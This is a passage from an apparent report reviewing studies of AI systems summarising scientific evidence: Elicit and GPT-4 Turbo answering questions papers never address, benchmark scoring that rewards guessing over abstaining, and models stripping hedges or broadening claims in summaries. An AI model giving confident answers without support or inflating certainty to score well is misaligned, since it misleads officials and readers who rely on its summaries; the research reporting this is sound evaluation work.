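Weighing evidence also involves noticing what a study does not report. *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* (Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems can do this, using 33 papers on fisheries that Pacific island communities manage themselves. The researchers asked 11 questions of each paper, such as how the community monitors its fishery, which made 363 pairs of paper and question. Human reviewers found no answer for 26% of the pairs. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo and Elicit, the research assistant whose searches missed most of the relevant health studies. They ran both in January 2024, so the scores describe systems nearly three years old.

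Elicit gave an answer for all but one of the 363 pairs, even though its "high-accuracy mode" was on. In 27% of the pairs, it answered where the human reviewers had found nothing. GPT-4 Turbo did this in 15% of pairs, and in 21% it missed an answer the humans had found. Spillias and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was below 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and below zero for Elicit.

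The researchers checked the passages that the systems quoted to support their answers and found all but one in the papers. But an answer can be wrong even when the text quoted for it is real. For a paper on Roviana Lagoon in the Solomon Islands, the human reviewer found no answer to the question about monitoring. Elicit answered that the community monitored its resources through interviews, historical aerial photographs and satellite images, which sounds much more like the methods of the study itself. Someone who checked only whether the paper mentioned those methods would find them all.

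Some of Elicit's apparent false answers were probably human oversights. When the researchers rechecked 56 doubtful cases, they judged that the AI answer was faithful to the paper in 28, often with more detail than the human answer. In 21 cases the AI answer was true but too general, and in seven the system had clearly misread the question. Even so, a system that answers almost every question, including those a paper doesn't address, can't help a reviewer find gaps in the evidence.

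Models can also understate the strength of evidence. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* (2026) used a language model to classify abstracts by whether they supported a possible Alzheimer's treatment. Experts checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with 82%. In all nine disagreements, the model classed weak or indirect evidence as "neutral" and the experts called it "positive". The prompt restricted the model to the text it received and allowed "neutral" as an answer, which may explain much of its caution. Fifty abstracts are too few to rule out occasional overstatement.

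### Why guessing pays

A model may answer confidently even when it is likely to be wrong, and one explanation is how developers score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining, such as by saying "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores none. Under this rule, guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

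Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The Red List test worked the same way. The models were told to answer "null" if they could not determine a species' status, but only an exact match with the true category counted as correct.

Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. The examiner picks a confidence threshold, *t*, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is:

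*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, each error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points by answering, so it should abstain. With a 90% chance, it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

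A model can take the penalty for wrong answers into account only if the prompt states it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call for "open rubric" tests, which include the scoring rule in the prompt. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

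The same experiment shows how ordinary scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. This reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

The arithmetic is sound, and it would apply equally to a RAG system whose search has failed. It is less certain how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks, because the experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favour, but the researchers did not compare models trained under different rules. An unsure writer of an evidence summary can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or describe a disagreement, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" does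 not cover all of this.

### How training affects calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. If a well-calibrated system gives 70% confidence to each of 100 claims, about 70 of them should be true.

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages of training, models learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this tends to produce models that are roughly calibrated in a technical sense, meaning that the probabilities they assign to pieces of text match how common such text is. These models still generate falsehoods, even if everything in their training text is true. A model can learn spelling because the same patterns recur constantly, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least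 20% of birthdays wrong. Much conservation evidence may be more like birthdays than spelling, since the result of a trial at one pond may appear in only one paper.

In the second stage, post-training, developers tune the model to be useful and to avoid errors. This often includes preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to Kalai and colleagues, such methods have reduced some errors, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) observed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that post-training reduces falsehoods while making the model less calibrated. Some of this loss of calibration is unavoidable, because a model that stops producing plausible false birthdays no longer matches the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

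Preference training would create a more serious problem if it also taught models to sound surer than they should, which could happen if the people who compare answers tend to prefer firm ones to hedged ones. The studies described here do not settle whether this happens, because none of them compared a model's hedging before and after preference training. Overconfidence is not inevitable, either. In a talk on the 2025 paper, co-author Santosh Vempala said there was no reason in principle why post-training could not eliminate hallucinations.

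### Whether hedging words track confidence

A hedge is a word such as "may" or "suggests" that marks a claim as uncertain. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested whether models hedge more when they are wrong. They trained a small program on human ratings to turn phrases such as "I believe it was probably" into confidence scores. They then estimated how often a randomly chosen right answer would sound more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and a score of 1 is perfect. These results, from September 2025, are for SimpleQA:

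| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge if unsure | Asked for a numerical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

GPT-5's ordinary wording did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and instructing it to hedge made little difference. But when the researchers asked it to state its confidence as a number, the number was moderately informative, so the model could signal doubt that its normal prose left out. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative but its numbers were useless, so no single instruction would work for both models. GPT-5 mini's high score for plain questions is probably due partly to abstention, because this model often declines to answer and the method counts a refusal as zero confidence.

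Training can also help. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on answers hedged to match how much its own responses varied. On a different set of questions, the model's score for plain questions rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

A model might also use hedges consistently, with "perhaps" always marking the same level of confidence, even if people would read the word differently. Liu and Cohan tested this in May 2026 in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. They asked each question several times and counted how many of the repeat answers contradicted a given sentence. If two in ten did, they scored the model's internal confidence in that sentence as 0.8. They then averaged the scores for each hedge.

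Within one set of questions, the averages were fairly stable. For GPT-5, a hedge's average differed by about 0.11 from the model's internal confidence in new sentences. The difference grew to 0.26 when the researchers applied averages from one set of questions to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all marked nearly the same level of confidence, so they carried little information. Larger models were generally more consistent but distinguished less between hedges.

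Most models ranked their expressions of confidence in a similar order from task to task, but much of that order came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out unhedged sentences. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but should not assume that its "likely" and "possibly" mark different levels of confidence, as "likely" and "very likely" do in an IPCC report.

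Liu and Cohan measure a model's internal confidence by how consistent its answers are, and the models in He's policy test were often consistently wrong. This confidence also differs from the strength of the evidence. In the sentence "compression stockings may reduce swelling", the word "may" should mean that the studies were weak. A model could write that sentence every time, and so count as fully confident in it, even though the evidence was of low certainty. Neither hedging study tested long reports, in which a reader would often have to work out whether "may" reflects doubt about the studies or about the model's own answer.

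## How summaries become more certain than their sources

When a model summarises a paper, the authors have already decided how cautious to sound, and the model only has to keep their caution. Most papers contain some. In six of eight journals, Thelwall found hedges in nearly every article. The exceptions were journals on fractals and electronics, where mathematical results may not need them. Yet a rewrite can remove this caution by changing a word or two, as in these invented sentences about fencing ponds to protect newts:

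| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | Fencing may help newts to breed. | Fencing helps newts to breed. |
| Quantity to generic | Most fenced ponds hold newts. | Fenced ponds hold newts. |
| Past to present tense | Fencing the ponds reduced newt deaths. | Fencing ponds reduces newt deaths. |
| Finding to recommendation | The fenced ponds had more newts. | Wardens should fence ponds. |

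Dropping the hedge makes the claim sound more certain, and the other changes make it broader. "Fenced ponds hold newts" is a generic, meaning a present-tense claim about a whole category that gives no quantity, and it leaves out the fenced ponds that have no newts. "Reduces" turns a result from particular ponds in particular years into a rule for ponds in general. The recommendation depends on things the study may not have measured, such as the cost of the fence or whether it also keeps out toads.

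An overgeneralisation is a claim about a wider group or setting than the source supports. Certainty distortion is a change in how certain a claim sounds when a model rewrites it. Both can occur even when every number and reference is correct.

### Broader claims

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from four multidisciplinary ones, including *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 covered 100 full articles on clinical studies. Two coders marked a text as "generalised" if it stated any result as a generic claim, in the present tense or as a recommendation. A third coder, who did not know which texts came from models, recoded 100 texts and agreed closely with the first two (kappa 0.79 to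 0.95).

The models broadened many claims. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two stated doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which leaves out the doses, the duration and the comparison. Another abstract said its findings had implications for government communicators, but Claude 2 wrote that communicators should consider using more formal designs.

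The newest models summarised only the 100 medical abstracts, so those give the fairest comparison. The table shows the share of texts with at least one generalised conclusion:

| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
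| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is a generous reading, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was twice that of the abstracts, and a sample of 100 could easily fail to confirm a real difference of that size. The rate also rose with each version of Claude. Among the other models, newer ones mostly did worse than older ones, except for ChatGPT-4.5. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is little help in choosing a current model.

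Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made the results worse, raising the odds of a generalised conclusion across the abstract summaries by a factor of 1.9. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step had no significant effect overall. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect of the accuracy instruction to the way people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, but this is speculation they did not test. The accuracy instruction never mentioned tense or scope, which might explain why it didn't help, but not why it made the results worse.

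They also compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists write short summaries of new medical studies for other doctors. It had covered all 100 of the full articles. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The odds of one were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, taken together, as in the specialists' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

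Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 4.85 does not mean that the models generalised nearly five times as often. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, this ratio would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did. The pooled figure combines ratios that ranged from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include any Claude models.

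### Whether a broader claim is a wrong one

Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a summary's claims went beyond its source, not whether they went beyond the evidence. Their coding scheme records the grammar of a claim, so changing "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence linking weight-loss surgery to less cancer counted as an overgeneralisation. Few readers would act differently after reading the second version. A generic or present-tense claim can also be justified. Someone summarising 30 good trials that all agree may reasonably write that a treatment works, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that science needs such statements.

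Scientists often generalise too. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 (54%) already contained a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of those were medical. The other 88 were among the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts, leaving only 12 in which a model could introduce a generalised conclusion. The large increases therefore come from medicine, where journals often prefer the past tense. The study gives no separate figures for ecology, and a conservation abstract written in generics would count as generalised before a model summarised it.

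Still, the errors were mostly in one direction. ChatGPT-4o added a generalised conclusion to 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and removed one from three abstracts. Random variation in grammar would have made these numbers closer. The change most likely to mislead a policymaker, turning a finding into a recommendation, was also the rarest in the models for which the paper gives a breakdown. With a plain request, the four older models made this change in at most six of 200 summaries, whereas they turned quantified claims into generics in 13 to 53. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated generics higher than laypeople and experts did, so models may also be poor at spotting the problem in their own output.

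### More certain claims

A claim can keep its scope and still gain certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this for five small or mid-sized models. Suppose that *c* is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. The change for one source and its rewrite is:

*δ* = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

The certainty distortion (CD) of a model on a set of texts is then the share of pairs in which certainty changed at all:

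*CD* = (number of pairs with *δ* ≠ 0) ÷ (number of all pairs)

CD counts rises and falls equally, so Belem and colleagues also report the two separately. Because *c* can't be measured directly from a text, they estimated only the difference in *c* between each source and its rewrite. GPT-5.4 mini compared the two without being told which was which. It judged which one stated its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions, they counted the pair as unchanged.

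The scientific material was 397 single-sentence findings from several disciplines. The models either paraphrased each finding or rewrote it for *The New York Times*. The medical material was 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, which the models paraphrased or simplified for patients. These are the CD rates:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
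|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

When AI rewrites changed the certainty of a claim, they usually raised it. Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both science and medicine. For example, one paper said that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini wrote that it "is" strongest. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B were roughly balanced on scientific findings, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-ray reports. Some rewrites made firm claims more tentative. One paper stated that higher crop yields were "shown to be" more effective at reducing land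 use when combined with regulation, but the rewrite said only that the results "suggest" this.

When the researchers compared the most cautious quarter of the scientific findings with the most confident quarter, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the cautious findings but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. Claude and Gemini even strengthened about 20% of the findings that were already confident. This suggests that certainty doesn't rise only because cautious sentences have more room to rise than to fall. Shortening explains part of the rise, because hedges are easy to cut. But among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in about half.

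The experiment closest to an evidence summary used 500 whole abstracts from five fields, including earth and environmental sciences. The models paraphrased each abstract or summarised its main finding in one sentence, as if for a literature review. The judge matched up the claims before comparing them. CD was lower, at 15% to 25% of claims, but far more one-sided, with rises in certainty 3 to 11 times as common as falls. These figures deserve less trust than the single-sentence ones because the researchers did not check this version of the judge against human judgments.

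### When readers disagree

They did check the single-sentence judge against human ratings. After exclusions, 129 people with university degrees each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. The raters often disagreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as kappa) of about 0.25. The judge's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, while a typical person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.34.

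The judge is therefore a better guide to the average reader than one randomly chosen reader would be, but that is a modest standard. When people differ this much, a verdict on a single sentence means little. A rate over hundreds of sentences is more informative because individual errors partly cancel out, unless the judge is biased in one direction.

Much of the disagreement seems to concern very small changes. In an earlier exercise, three of the researchers compared sentences that they had deliberately made more or less certain, and agreed well (kappa was about 0.74). On pairs meant to be equally certain, kappa fell to 0.22. An early version of the judge showed the same pattern. It identified the direction of the change in 91 of 100 strengthened sentences and 99 of 100 weakened ones, but it also reported changes in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equal, nine of them increases in certainty.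 The lowest rates in the table, such as 12.5% for simplified X-ray reports, may therefore be mostly noise, but rates of 60% or 75% can't be.

The measured rate of distortion depends on the method, so the models' tendency to raise certainty is better established than any particular percentage. If only the judge's "clearly" verdicts count, CD for news rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4–16%, depending on the model. That lower range is probably the better guide to how many claims changed in a way most readers would notice. On this stricter count, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A separate classifier, trained on human ratings of certainty, gave rates of 29% to 42% for the same task and found more rises than falls in all five models.

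### Better instructions and bigger models

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the scientific tasks: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average CD fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced rises and falls in certainty about equally. Only the third brought rises and falls close to balance.

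That request is worth including in a prompt, but about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their source. The claims that were too strong were matched by others that were too weak, which is little help to a reader. If a briefing overstates the case for a wildlife crossing and understates the case for a speed limit, its comparison of the two will be wrong.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy backfired, but a similar instruction, "do not hallucinate", did no such harm in this study. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so asking for accuracy may not always backfire. Telling a model exactly what to preserve, for example "keep the past tense", seems more promising than asking for accuracy, but neither study tested this kind of instruction.

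In some model families, larger models changed certainty less often. On news rewriting, CD was 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 66.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. CD was similar for the smallest and largest GPT-5.4 models (44.3% and 46.1%), but the direction of the changes shifted. The full GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of findings, so it lowered certainty in 31%. An official using that model for this task would have more reason to worry about understated evidence than overstated evidence.

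### Whether less randomness helps

Many systems let developers set a model's temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next token is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. The two studies appear to disagree about whether this setting is as careful as it sounds.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend low temperature settings for important work. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20% compared with a temperature of 1, and that most of the additional changes were increases in certainty.

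Both results could be right, because a claim's scope and certainty can change independently. A model that turned "Fencing increased newt numbers at our ponds" into "Fencing may help newts" would overgeneralise the claim but also make it less certain. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broader claims in the summaries they studied often contained words such as "may" and "suggests", so their coders marked as overgeneralised some sentences that a judge of certainty might have rated as cautious.

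Human authors also exaggerate in more than one way. *RIGOURATE* (2026) analysed overstated claims in scientific papers. The more overstated a claim was, the more it used words of probability, such as "will", and words of extent, such as "fully". Words that present evidence, such as "show" and "demonstrate", became slightly less common. A tool that looked only for strong verbs would miss much of this exaggeration.

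It is also possible that temperature affects scope and certainty in the same way and that something else explains the conflicting results. Peters and Chin-Yee produced only 400 of their summaries at temperature 0, using older models and whole abstracts, while the other team used newer models and single sentences. The baselines also differed. To settle the question, researchers would need to have the same models write summaries at several temperatures, then score each summary for both scope and certainty. Until then, a low temperature is not a dependable safeguard, and most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change the setting.

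### From a paper to a briefing note

Evidence usually reaches a decision-maker after several rewrites. An ecologist's results might become an abstract, then an entry in an AI synthesis, then a paragraph in an adviser's briefing note and finally a bullet point for a minister. If each rewrite can make the results sound more certain, the effect could build up.

Suppose each rewrite inflates 20% of the claims that are still intact. After one rewrite, 80% are intact. After two, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% are intact, and after five, 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% are, so 67% have been inflated.

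Belem and colleagues tested a chain of this length by having each model paraphrase its own output repeatedly and comparing every version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of X-ray sentences after one paraphrase, the same rate as in the example. After five paraphrases the figure was 40%, compared with the 67% that a constant 20% rate would produce. The share of sentences whose certainty had not been raised fell from 80% to 60% over the last four paraphrases, a net loss of about 7% of the remaining sentences each time.

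The simple calculation fails because some claims are more easily overstated than others. Only half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge, and a sentence such as "The right lung is clear" can hardly become more certain. The first paraphrase probably overstates many of the easiest cases, leaving those that are harder to overstate. The levelling-off was even sharper for scientific findings, with most of the distortion appearing in the first paraphrase and little after that.

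Even at forty per cent, about four claims in a ten-claim note would sound firmer than the original. In the X-ray sentences, claims that had become firmer seldom returned to their original strength, and increases continued to accumulate up to the fifth version. One sentence changed in steps small enough for a reviewer to accept: there "could be" fluid around the lungs, then fluid "may be present", then fluid was present.

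For scientific text, the first rewrite is the most valuable one to check. An adviser who compares a briefing note with the AI synthesis behind it may find that they match closely, because the hedges were already missing from the synthesis. The adviser would have to compare the note with the original paper to see the change.

A real chain could do better or worse than the one in this experiment. A knowledgeable adviser might restore a missing caveat, which a model paraphrasing its own sentence has little basis for doing. But people usually shorten a sentence, simplify it and fit it to a purpose rather than paraphrase it five times, and both shortening and rewriting for a news audience made inflation more common. Each stage can also change the sentence in a different way, so that the first drops "may", the next drops "in lowland ponds" and the last adds "should".

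Certainty may now increase before a paper is even summarized, because researchers use language models to write papers. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared nearly 45,000 machine-learning papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Hedges in abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. The drop is consistent with models removing hedges as they polish drafts, but the comparison can't show that they caused it, and the paper limits the finding to machine learning. If the same thing is happening in ecology, a summary could match its source perfectly and still be more certain than the researchers' first draft.

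### Press officers and journalists

People exaggerated research long before language models did. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) studied 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They graded causal wording from weakest to strongest: wine is "associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" the risk, or "increases" the risk. They counted a press release as exaggerated if it made a stronger causal claim than any in the paper's abstract or discussion.

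By that standard, 33% of the relevant press releases exaggerated a causal claim, 40% gave stronger advice than the paper did, and 36% overstated what research on animals or cells meant for humans. Journalists usually repeated these exaggerations. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the press release did not. An AI tool that retrieves a university's press release instead of the paper would start from the same exaggerated text.

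Press releases from scientific journals were more careful. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found exaggerated advice in 23% of them and exaggerated causal claims in 21%. The *Journal Watch* experts barely differed from the articles they summarised. Because people vary this widely, replacing a specialist reviewer with a model could easily lower the standard, while replacing a university press office might not.

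The percentages from these studies can't be ranked directly, because a shift that counts as certainty distortion can be far too small to count as exaggeration in a press release. Belem and colleagues made a closer comparison by running their judge on news sentences that people had written about the same 397 findings. The judge detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of those sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' versions.

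That gap probably overstates the journalists' advantage. All 397 findings had news versions that scored at least four out of five for matching the original, so the worst human exaggerations may have been excluded. The journalists were also writing whole articles and could put a caveat in another sentence, whereas the models had to fit everything into one. A fair test would give people and models the same findings and instructions.

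Sumner and colleagues studied 996 press releases from universities and journals and found caveats on only 14% of causal claims and 15% of explicit advice. Releases with caveats received no less coverage, although the fear that nobody will want the story is a common reason for leaving caveats out. When a release included a caveat, the odds that the news story also had one were more than nine times higher. This is a correlation, and journalists may have been more careful with some topics for other reasons, but it suggests that a caveat visible in the source has a reasonable chance of surviving a human rewrite.

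## How readers respond to fluent and confident summaries

A missing hedge does harm only if it changes what a reader believes or does. An adviser who opened the original paper would find the hedge, and one who distrusted all chatbots might discount "fencing helps newts" anyway. But few readers can check every claim in a summary, so they judge it partly by how it reads. Readers are more likely to accept AI output that is wrong, which is called overreliance, if they trust a summary for qualities that have little to do with whether its claims are true.

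### Why good writing can pass for good evidence

Ease of reading can affect whether people believe a statement. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported that people judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true slightly more often when the colour of the print made them easy to read. Fluent writing may have a similar effect, though prose style is very different from print colour. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, quote a reader with machine-learning expertise who attributed a research abstract written by a small language model to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem".

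Citations can suggest that somebody has checked the claims, but the evidence on how they affect readers is mixed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, but also evidence that citations can raise trust when the sources give weak support.

People also tend to accept advice from automated systems without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias to the limits of human attention and concluded that people skip checks most often when their mental workload is heavy. Language models may make the problem worse because they advise on any subject in the same tone, including subjects the user has no routine for checking.

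Readers can take length and detail as signs of knowledge. This is often reasonable when a person wrote the text, since someone who knows nothing about newts would struggle to write a page about them. But a language model can write that page whether or not it has good evidence.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of an explanation affects readers. In their experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

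They then scored how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same scale that Tao and colleagues used for hedges, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own confidence scored about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on exam questions and 0.78 for GPT-4o on trivia. The confidence of people who read the models' explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers might be wrong, but readers mostly did not get it from the explanations.

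A second experiment used explanations of three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, a task on which they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

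People had much less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements were more accurate. This analysis simulated the effect from existing responses, so nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout.

Even in those cases, people's own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A reader who correctly suspects an error still needs another source of information to fix it.

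The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People used to more reliable chatbots would overestimate the models' accuracy in this test. That weakens the evidence that people trust models too much in general, but it doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Plain statements and emphatic ones

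*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI response's influence did not simply increase with how emphatic it was. In the preregistered experiment, 304 US adults rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response to each. The responses were hedged ("might"), plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly"), and had either little detail (one citation and one key fact) or more detail (at least two citations, facts and statistics).

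On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Extra detail added about 3.7 points and made people more likely to switch sides. Plain wording also produced significantly more switches than hedged wording, but emphatic wording did not. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may put readers off. This is plausible, but they tested plain and emphatic wording only against hedged wording, not against each other.

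Plain statements matter most for evidence summaries because models usually write them. Wu and colleagues noticed that the responses contained no hedges by default. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, likewise report that people rely even more on plain answers than on emphatic ones. A summary could therefore mislead without words like "undoubtedly", just by changing "may help" to "helps".

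The AI's factual answers in Wu's experiment were always correct, so being persuaded often helped participants, and the share of factual claims they judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The experiment therefore shows what persuades readers, but not whether they would reject a confidently stated error. It also can't separate the effect of citations from the effects of facts and statistics, because all three increased together.

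Participants moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of cases, sometimes because they had misunderstood it. Hedged responses made up a third of the total but preceded 39% of the moves away. Some readers may take "this might work" as a reason to think it doesn't, which would be a mistake if the evidence is weak but favourable.

Hedges may also have different effects in different languages. Rathi and colleagues asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard geography question or look the answer up. Participants ignored expressions of uncertainty more often in Japanese than in English. This could matter when an international body translates a summary, although participants saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's...".

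The same researchers also asked models to answer exam questions in five languages and say how sure they were. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong, with rates ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The answers date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are probably lower now.

### Errors that readers miss

Confident wording can also make readers less critical without making them agree more. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one AI explanation each. It concerned a moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario. Most of the explanations contained an error that the researchers had planted. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7:

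| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of participants did not report a missing step, even though the researchers had asked them to look for errors and shown them the picture and scenario. An official reading a synthesis usually has neither the prompt nor the original studies, so missing evidence may be even harder to notice. However, some participants may have noticed the gap but decided it was not "a factual or logical error".

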